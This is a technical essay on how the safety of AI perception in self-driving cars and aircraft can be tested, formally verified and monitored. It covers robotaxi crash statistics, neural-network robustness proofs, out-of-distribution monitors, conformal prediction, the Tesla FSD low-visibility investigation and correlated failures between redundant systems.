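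The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the tester knows where the detector fails. By the rule of three, 500 failure-free scenes from ordinary traffic are compatible with a failure rate of 0.6 percent in such traffic, which is 600 times the estimate. If the detector also fails on an unsuspected kind of ordinary scene, this test could easily miss it.

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a recent method that first searches for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions and then concentrates tests there. It also tests some scenes from ordinary use, in case the search was poor. If a fraction α of the tests comes from the targeted scenes and the rest from ordinary use, no test's weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), so a single unexpected failure cannot dominate the estimate. In tests on a simulated cruise control system and a simulated drone, the method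 gave tighter limits on the failure rate than random sampling. In DNV's cruise control example, distance and speed largely determine what is dangerous, but nobody has a comparably short list of what makes a street scene hard for a camera.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) applied importance sampling to traffic. Feng and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test at critical moments, and weighted the results by how often such manoeuvres occur in normal driving. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks among virtual vehicles. Their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. The method assumes that the traffic model has the right frequency for rare manoeuvres. If drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as the model predicts, the estimate for crashes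 of that kind will be half the true rate. Real cameras also cannot detect virtual vehicles, so such tests reveal more about a car's decisions than its perception. Simulated images have their own problems with realism.

### What robotaxi mileage can support

When RAND published its calculation, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and differences.

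| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95 |
| Any injury | about 182 | about 1,023 | 82 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93 |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. With three serious crashes, the 95 percent upper limit on the expected number is 7.8, so the reduction would still be at least 87 percent if the human figure is right. The human figure is the weaker part of the comparison because drivers do not report every crash. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

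Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) handled the reporting problem differently in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read descriptions of crashes up to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 percent less often per mile than human drivers and had an 81 percent lower rate of injury crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The judgements are subjective, but both methods show a large benefit.

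The benefit varies by place and type of crash. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that the institute found a reduction of 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers', though the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco over a longer period.

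The record therefore supports the claim that Waymo's service causes fewer injuries than average human driving on the city streets where it operates. The claim does not extend to freeways, which Waymo leaves out of the comparison, or to snow, which is rare in its current cities. Other companies cannot use the result to support claims about their own vehicles. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers because its competitors publish little or no mileage data.

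Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths because it does not yet have enough miles. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles required. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would reach 435 million miles about 41 weeks after June 2026, which would be enough if there had been only one death. Waymo could therefore show a benefit fairly soon if its fleet prevents 90 percent of deaths, but if it prevents only 20 percent, driving the 5 billion miles in RAND's example would take about 24 years. A proper comparison would also need the death rate for human drivers on the same streets, which may differ from the national rate.

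A low average failure rate can still hide behaviour that people would not accept. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Phil Koopman (2025) argues that concentrated risks matter as well as net failure rates, for example when a car drives negligently or when risk shifts from one group of people to another. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses while their overall injury rate remained far below that of human drivers. Crash rates also depend on planning, braking and the behaviour of other drivers, not just perception, so they cannot show how often the cars fail to detect a child.

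### When the software changes

Waymo's miles come from many software versions, so a critic could argue that only the miles driven since the last update count. The school-bus failures support this objection because they increased after a single release. Waymo replies that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that it assesses each new version separately before release. On that account, its crash record is a check on whether the assessment process works.

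Some safety claims can be supported even if miles driven by earlier versions don't count. Suppose a version stays in service for eight weeks and drives 32 million miles. Human drivers would have about 121 injury crashes over that distance, which is plenty for a comparison. They would have about seven serious ones, so if the version had none, its record would support a claim that its rate is at least 55 percent below theirs. But this evidence comes only after the public has been exposed to the new software, and no version would drive far enough to support a claim about deaths.

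When we assess how far to trust a company's release process, each release counts as one trial. If one of its last 30 releases introduced a serious problem, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the chance that the next one will too is about 15 percent, however many millions of miles the cars drove between releases.

Developers could instead extrapolate from the improvement across versions as faults are repaired, but this can still require an impractical amount of testing. In one of the conventional programs on which Butler and Finelli tested this approach, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as programmers removed faults. If the trend continued, reaching the standard for flight control would mean removing 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. The extrapolation is even less reliable for a neural network, because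 retraining to correct one error can change its output for other inputs.

A more direct method is to run the old and new versions on the same recorded encounters. If their outputs match in all of n independent encounters, the new version's failure rate exceeds the old one's by at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Three million matching encounters would limit the increase to about one in a million. Updates are supposed to change some outputs, so engineers have to decide whether each difference is an improvement. Recordings also cannot show what happens after the new version makes a different decision, because the car would then be in a scene that nobody recorded.

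## Can correct perception be proved mathematically?

Testing covers only a sample of the inputs a system could receive, while a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many. This makes proof attractive for perception models, where tiny changes to an image can alter the answer. Researchers usually prove local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to every image within a stated distance of a given image.

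Let x₀ be the image, y its label and f_k(x) the network's score for class k. The claim is that

f_y(x) > f_k(x) for every other class k, whenever |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

If black is 0 and white is 1, setting ε to 1/255 lets every colour value move up or down by one grey level, independently of the others. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values, so even this small neighbourhood contains far too many images to test one by one.

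### How a proof works

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5. A network with two neurons computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.7,

and a positive score s means "pedestrian". For this image, s is 0.3. We want to prove that s stays positive when each pixel changes by up to 0.1.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The lower bound on the score is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.1, and because this is negative, the proof fails.

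The bound is correct but too pessimistic. The sum h₁ is lowest when both pixels are 0.4, but h₂ is highest when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4, so no image can produce both extremes. Kohli and colleagues call methods with this weakness sound but incomplete, meaning that such a method's proofs are valid, but it can fail to prove something true.

Linear bound propagation tracks how each neuron depends on the pixels. In this range, h₂ never exceeds the line 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Substituting this line for h₂ gives s ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.8, which is at least 0. This bound is tighter than −0.1 but still not positive.

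An exact solver splits the problem into cases. If x₁ is at most x₂, then h₂ is 0 and s = x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ is larger, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and s = 2x₂ − 0.7, which is also at least 0.1. The score is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. If the pixels could change by 0.2, the solver would find a counterexample, since s is −0.1 when both pixels are 0.3.

Each neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so 100 such neurons produce about 10³⁰ cases. Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, made exact proofs practical for small networks by splitting a neuron into its on and off cases only when needed. The leading tools now compute linear bounds first, split a neuron only if the bounds are inconclusive, and then compute new bounds for each case.

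### What current tools can prove

An early test for Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

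The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 92 percent with no penalties for wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. The table shows the winner's results on some of the image tasks.

| Network | Weights | Colour values per image | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples |
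|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ResNet, small photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| ResNet, small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Vision transformer, small photographs | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifier | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
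| Simplified YOLO detector | unclear | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel, while the winner left 77 problems unsettled for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The success rates don't describe typical networks either, because the people who proposed the problems had often removed the easy ones. The traffic-sign results are the most worrying, because no tool proved any of the 45 robustness claims, even though one of those classifiers is right on 96 percent of ordinary test images.

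A reported proof can also be wrong because of an error in the program that produced it. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The scoring rules count a reported proof as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample, and the people who proposed the problems had already removed most of those with known counterexamples. ACT was penalized for seven wrong answers on a different set of 72 problems, so some of its transformer proofs may be wrong too. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many tools also assume the network's arithmetic is exact, but real chips round their results, which can change the answer in borderline cases.

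Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this lowers their accuracy. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, a network trained this way for the competition classified 83.5 percent of test images correctly. For 66.0 percent, the tool could also prove stability against changes of two grey levels. For changes of eight grey levels, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. The ordinary network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on the same collection classified 95.3 percent correctly.

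### Proofs for object detectors

The property to prove is more complicated for a detector than for a classifier because a detector outputs many boxes. The competition's YOLO problems use images of only 52 by 52 pixels and require the detector to keep reporting the original object in at least one box with enough confidence. A proof of this rules out missing the object, but not reporting others that do not exist.

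Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, studied a small network that draws a box around a runway as an aircraft approaches. They required the area shared by this box and the correct one to stay at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

The team used 40 synthetic images of one airport in clear weather. With changes of up to 0.0004 in each colour value, they could prove the property for 97.2 percent of the boxes. At 0.0008, the figure fell to 27.8 percent. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, these changes are a tenth and a fifth of a grey level. The result also depended heavily on the method. With a cruder bound on the overlap, the team could prove the property for only 25 percent of the boxes at 0.0004, with the same network and images.

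Formal verification has since reached somewhat larger detectors. *LipSSD*, a 2026 paper on making detectors more robust, mentions a certified runway detector based on YOLOv2 that works on 128-by-128-pixel crops. But the paper concludes that formal verification is not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size because it needs only their answers. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter describe the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this procedure, not to the original network.

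The noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer cannot change if the image moves by less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a move is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values. If we know only p_A, the worst case is that every other copy gets the same wrong answer, and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

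The method works because two nearby images have almost the same noisy copies, so any network must classify the two sets similarly. Changing the image by a distance d can reduce p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) at worst. If σ is 0.5 and p_A is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.326, and a change of 0.5 leaves at least about 91 percent of the copies with the original answer. That answer is guaranteed to keep its majority for any change smaller than R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16.

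With colour values that run from 0 to 1, a guarantee of radius 1.16 does not cover a uniform brightness change of one grey level, the smallest that an ordinary image file can record. Brightening the whole image spreads the change over 150,528 values, so each can rise by only 1.16/√150,528 ≈ 0.003, or 0.76 of a grey level.

More copies do not help much. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same answer, we could be 99.9 percent confident only that p_A is at least 0.99993. The radius would then be about 1.9, which allows a uniform change of 1.25 grey levels. More noise would extend the radius, but noise of 0.5 already hides much of the detail in an image.

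Other ordinary changes also fall outside the radius. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, which moves the image a distance of √3 ≈ 1.73. If neighbouring colour values typically differ by 0.05, shifting the image by one pixel moves it a distance of about 19, or 17 times the radius.

The radius can also be too large. Consider a distant pedestrian who covers 4 by 10 pixels and differs from the road by 0.1 in each of the three colour values. Removing this person from the image changes it by a distance of 0.1 × √120 ≈ 1.10. If the empty road has a certified answer of "no pedestrian" with a radius of 1.16, the image with the pedestrian falls within that radius and is guaranteed to get the same answer. This can happen because distance in colour values does not reflect whether a change matters.

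### Stability without truth

The central objection to robustness proofs is that they show a network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. A network that answers "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly stable, and a tool could prove this for any perturbation size ε. To avoid this problem, researchers usually report certified accuracy, which counts an image only if the network's answer is both correct and provably stable. But an answer counts as correct if it matches a label that a person supplied, so certified accuracy still depends on those labels being right.

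The proofs also cover only images very close to the chosen ones, and a car's next camera frame will almost never be within a grey level of a test image. Certified accuracy on 10,000 test images is therefore measured on a sample, and predicting performance on new images from it requires the same assumptions as for any other test score. A tool could try to prove stability for each new frame while the car is driving, but the frame has no label, so a stable answer could still be wrong.

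Bloomfield and Rushby separate verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks that the requirements would make the system safe in its environment. Only verification can, in principle, be perfectly accurate, but a pedestrian detector has no complete specification to verify against.

Engineers can prove that a network's answers are correct if they have a full specification. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes networks that developers check against a table of right answers for every combination of inputs at a chosen resolution. This is feasible for a few inputs, such as distance and speed, because five inputs with 20 levels each give 3.2 million combinations. For an image with 150,528 colour values at 256 levels each, the number of combinations has more than 362,000 digits, and nobody has a table of the right answers.

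### Proofs over realistic changes

One reply to the objection is to replace arbitrary pixel changes with changes that happen in the world. If a lamp brightens the whole image, all the colour values rise together, so a single number describes the change. In the runway study by Cohen and colleagues, the tool proved 86.1 percent of boxes stable under a brightness change of 0.006, and 75.0 percent under independent pixel changes of 0.0006, a tenth of that size.

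Fog can be treated similarly. A standard formula changes each colour value x to t·x + (1 − t)·a, where a is the colour of the fog. The fraction t is e^(−βd), where d is the distance to the object and β is the fog's density. If β is 0.03 per metre, an object 50 metres away keeps 22 percent of its own colour. A solver could divide the range of densities into small steps and prove each step separately. The result would hold only if the distance to every point in the image is right and the formula describes real fog. The formula leaves out the glare of headlights, for instance.

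Camera movement is harder to verify, because each pixel's value changes irregularly as edges pass over it. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, calculate how the image of a flat surface changes when the camera moves. They use straight lines to bound each colour value as the camera moves, and pass these bounds to a solver. They tested the method on a network that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. The method certified 16 percent of test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres, and 1 percent for rotations of 1 degree.

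These figures are low partly because the network was not trained for robustness. The bounds also include some images that no camera movement would produce, so failing to certify an image does not prove that the network fails on it. In tests on three sets of competition networks, with sideways turns of up to 5 degrees, the tool certified 25 percent of handwritten digits, 7 percent of small photographs and no traffic signs, although many of the traffic-sign attempts ran out of time.

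The winner proved 93 of the competition's own 100 camera-movement problems, so these look much easier. Some of the movements are a hundredth of a millimetre, and the rotations are as small as 0.00025 degrees.

Durand and colleagues' method assumes that the scene is flat and that nothing comes into view or disappears as the camera moves. These assumptions are reasonable for a road sign or a runway, but they fail when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, because the new image contains information that the old one lacked. If the camera only rotates in place, the scene need not be flat, but parts of it can still enter or leave the frame.

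### Proofs of the whole control loop

A more ambitious approach is to prove that the vehicle stays safe, rather than that a label stays the same. Sydney Katz and colleagues did this in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. They trained a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position and heading. Two further inputs, called latent variables, represent all other variation between images.

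Connecting the image generator to the steering network produces a single network that takes four inputs instead of thousands of colour values. A solver can then divide the possible positions and headings into small cells and calculate the range of steering commands for each cell. The equations of motion determine which cells the aircraft could reach next. If the calculation continues until no new cells appear, and no reachable cell lies off the taxiway, the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

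This answers much of the objection about truth, because the aircraft's real position is an input to the proof. If the network misjudges that position, the calculation includes the resulting steering error. The proof also covers every position in the chosen range, not only the neighbourhoods of test images. The computation has become fairly easy for a network of this size. In a competition benchmark based on the taxiing network, nine tools settled all 60 problems, each of which involved checking whether the steering command stays close to a simple linear rule.

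The proof also assumes that the generator can produce every image that matters. In the benchmark, the two latent variables range from −0.8 to 0.8 and must represent all the variation in light, shadows and surface markings. If the generator's training images contained no puddles, the proof does not cover an aircraft that encounters one. Checking the generator against real images still relies on sampling.

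### Contracts between perception and control

Engineers can avoid modelling the camera by asking how accurate perception has to be. Suppose an aircraft is p metres from the centre line and the perception model estimates p + e, where e is its error. Each second, the controller removes a fifth of the estimated distance, so the new position is

p′ = p − 0.2(p + e), and therefore |p′| ≤ 0.8|p| + 0.2|e|.

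If the perception model's error never exceeds 3 metres, an aircraft that starts within 3 metres of the centre line stays within 3 metres of it. Such a limit on error is called a perception contract, and the proof of safety relies only on that limit. The contract gives the model's developers a definite target without requiring them to specify what a taxiway looks like in pixels.

No one can prove that a neural network's error will stay within a fixed limit for every real image. Peper, Miao and colleagues therefore use probabilities instead in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025). They divide the vehicle's states into cells and record how often the perception model makes each kind of error in each cell. For example, if 10 of 1,000 estimates in a cell are badly wrong, the true rate probably lies between 0.5 and 1.8 percent. A program called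 a model checker then calculates the probability of a safe journey, using the rates within these ranges that are worst for safety.

The resulting guarantee is that, if the ranges contain the true error rates, a journey is safe with probability at least 1 − β. The confidence that they do is 1 − α. For a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect more data and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its error rates also fall within the ranges. If the new environment is very different, this probability drops, and developers can see that the original guarantee may not apply. They tested the method on a synthetic navigation task and a simulated car that climbs a hill, both much simpler than driving in traffic.

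The guarantee requires the recorded journeys to be a random sample of real ones, and the vehicle's motion to follow known equations. The model also assumes that the random part of the environment is independent from one step to the next. As with misses in neighbouring camera frames, this assumption can greatly understate the chance of a run of errors when the errors share a lasting cause, such as dirt on the lens. Engineers can add the lens's condition to the model, but then they need enough journeys with a dirty lens to measure the error rates.

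## Can monitors and backup systems contain perception errors?

Engineers use tests, searches and proofs to examine a perception model before it goes into use. Since some errors will remain, engineers can also try to catch them during operation, before they cause harm. Most designs combine two perspectives that Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish. From the trustworthiness perspective, developers build confidence in the learned component itself through careful training, analysis and testing. From the dependability perspective, they trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that can override it.

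Guards work well when they can check safety without interpreting an image. An unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace (a geofence). Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can detect that the aircraft is leaving this block and turn it back, whatever the neural network does. Designers can sometimes change the product to make such a guard possible. A shuttle bus on its own track, for example, does not need sophisticated perception of other traffic.

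In ordinary traffic, a guard has to know where other road users are. If it takes this from the main system's world model, it inherits that model's errors. Or gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. With a reaction delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a safety margin of 0.2 metres, it needs

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres

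to stop. If only 0.8 metres are reliably clear, the guard should block the movement. But if the robot's map is out of date and shows an empty aisle, the same arithmetic approves it. A guard in traffic therefore needs either its own perception or a warning that the main perception is unreliable.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor is meant to give such a warning. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) connect three monitors in series around a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

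- Before the network runs, a monitor checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was built for.
- Another monitor measures four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects values that were extremely rare in training.
- After the network runs, a third monitor rejects a detection if the network's internal activity falls outside the range recorded for correct detections.

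The monitors cover different problems. For instance, fog does not change the aircraft's position, so only the monitors that use the image or the network's activity can respond to it.

Out-of-distribution detection means looking for inputs unlike the training data. Many methods use the features that a network computes just before its answer. They record the typical features of each class in training and flag an image whose features are far from all of them. Other methods flag an image when the network's confidence in its answer is low.

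Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither distance nor confidence reliably indicates whether an input is unfamiliar. They trained a network to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which gave it no reason to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. When they tested it on dogs, a distance-based monitor had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. They also tested confidence-based monitors on 14 larger networks. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, the monitors accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones.

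The problem shrank slowly as networks got larger. Even with the largest network tested, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUC, because the features of the two groups overlapped. Training networks to be uncertain about selected unfamiliar images helped with most new kinds of object. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects in changed conditions, and a car has to recognise those objects too.

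A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would still miss errors on familiar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated such a detector using their knowledge of which images were unfamiliar. The most favourable case for the detector was when these images showed new classes of object, because the network was always wrong about them. Even then, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most experiments. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or adversarial.

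The share of errors that a detector of unfamiliar inputs misses depends heavily on how common those inputs are. Suppose a network is wrong on 5 percent of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. A perfect detector would miss about 5 percent of the errors if half of all images were unfamiliar, but 83 percent if only one in 100 were.

Such a detector can also reject good answers. In one of Guérin and colleagues' examples, brightening the images lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7 to 80.4 percent, so rejecting every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. The researchers therefore recommend judging a monitor by how many of the network's errors it catches.

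Developers can measure how often a monitor raises false alarms on familiar data, but nobody has a representative sample of all unfamiliar data. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) concludes that developers therefore cannot establish the true detection rate of advanced methods. Simpler checks are easier to assess. In the paper's example, half of all uses outside a system's intended scope occur because the car has left Germany. A location check catches 99 percent of these, so it detects at least 49.5 percent of all out-of-scope use.

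### Disagreement between networks and frames

Another warning sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks that process the same input. A standard formula separates this disagreement from ordinary ambiguity:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement,

where H measures uncertainty. Suppose four networks each give a shape a 50 percent chance of being a person. The total uncertainty is 0.693, and none of it is disagreement, because all four find the image ambiguous. If two networks are 99 percent sure that the shape is a person and two are 99 percent sure that it is not, the total is again 0.693, but 0.637 of it is disagreement.

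Li and colleagues object that this measures doubt about which known class is right, not doubt about whether the object belongs to any of them. They tested a related method that also estimates how much plausible versions of a network disagree. As the training data grew, these versions converged, and the method became worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

A monitor can also compare an object's position over time with the position the world model predicts. If a tracked vehicle suddenly disappears, the system can assume that something is hiding it and drive more cautiously. However, Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a network that cannot detect white trucks against clouds. The world model then predicts no white truck because it contains none, so the network's output matches the prediction until the car hits one.

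### A guarantee with a condition

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses a set of labelled examples to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. Suppose a detector gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for being a pedestrian. Developers run it on 999 pedestrians that were not in the training data, sort the scores and find that the tenth lowest is 0.08. The car then treats every object with a score of at least 0.08 as a possible pedestrian. The chance that the next pedestrian scores below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent.

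This works because the new pedestrian's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the combined ranking of 1,000, and it falls below the threshold only if it is among the lowest ten. The argument holds for any detector, but a poor one needs a low threshold, which makes the car brake for shadows. If the detector gives no score to ten of the 999 pedestrians, the threshold falls to zero and no longer separates pedestrians from anything else.

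The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means every order of the 1,000 pedestrians is equally likely. It fails if the developers collected the 999 examples on clear days and the car is now driving in fog. Exchangeability also fails if the examples are neighbouring video frames of a few dozen people.

Like test accuracy, the 1 percent is an average, so the miss rate at night can be much higher. Developers can set a separate threshold for night, but they need at least 99 examples of pedestrians at night to guarantee a miss rate of at most 1 percent, and 9,999 to guarantee at most one in 10,000.

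A system can also measure conditions such as fog directly. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose this for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. Their method combines readings of fog, rain, light and speed with evidence about the network to estimate how much to trust its current detections.

### Tesla's degradation detection

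Tesla's experience shows how monitoring can fail in ordinary use. Its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras and requires a driver to supervise it. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced degradation detection, software that is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

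By March 2026, NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD covered nine crashes. In those it had reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its vision was impaired or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The conditions that hid the vehicle should also have triggered the warning, so perception and monitoring failed together.

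Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla has also said that a method called direct photon counting stops glare from degrading camera performance. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced this method or which cars had it. Even if the method works as described, it may not help much in fog or dust, which can block light before it reaches the camera.

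The monitor's failure rate cannot be calculated from the nine crashes, because timely warnings may have prevented others. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to crashes being under-reported.

The investigation is now an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) also covers everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers this document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of camera-only perception, but the title does not show what Tesla concluded.

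Tesla had until 12 August to reply, and the investigation covered about 3.2 million cars, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 that cites the news site Electrek. The investigation still appeared to be open on 5 December, when the Chinese outlet 试驾备忘录 published the AI-generated article *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026).

### Why two channels can fail together

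A second perception system helps most if it fails in different scenes from the first. If each system fails in one scene in 10,000, the probability that both fail is

P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails).

The probability that A and B both fail is 10⁻⁸ only if their failures are independent, meaning B is no more likely to fail when A does. If B fails in a tenth of the scenes where A fails, the probability is 10⁻⁵, a thousand times higher.

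Differences in difficulty between scenes are enough to make failures coincide. Suppose one scene in 2,000 is hard, and each system fails in 20 percent of hard scenes and in no others. Each system then fails in one scene in 10,000 overall. Even if their failures are independent within the hard scenes, both fail with probability 0.2²/2,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. If both systems have the same failure probability p(x) in each scene x, the probability that both fail in a random scene is

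(average of p)² + variance of p.

The variance is zero only if every scene is equally difficult. If the two systems have trouble with different scenes, the covariance of their failure probabilities replaces the variance and can be zero or negative.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on conventional software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. But 1,255 inputs caused two or more versions to fail, far more than if the versions had failed independently.

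Neural networks often share errors too. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compared ten kinds of model on images that record many wavelengths of light. Of the pixels misclassified by at least one model, 30 percent were misclassified by seven or more. In one run, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, mostly by confusing two classes with similar spectra. Replacing one of these models with another would not have corrected those errors, though a sensor that measures something else might.

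Among 17 models that combine images and text, the correlation between errors averaged 0.67 within the same family of models and 0.53 between families, according to *Hidden Clones* (2026). The paper estimates that the 17 together are worth fewer than three independent voters. If two systems each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation r, both fail with probability

p² + r·p(1 − p).

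If each system fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴ and the correlation between their failures is r = 0.53, both fail with probability 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the second system would prevent only about half of the failures. The correlation may be different for failures this rare, but even a correlation of 0.01 gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶, 100 times that for independent systems.

Better models may share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, but it tested language models, not perception models. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but see no feasible way to prove that the systems fail independently. By the rule of three, confirming a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁸ would take about 300 million failure-free trials.

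### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Sensors that work on different physical principles are more likely to fail in different scenes. Sun glare can blind a camera without affecting radar. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, works in the dark. These sensors can still share a cause of failure. Fog, for example, scatters both the visible light that cameras use and lidar's laser beams.

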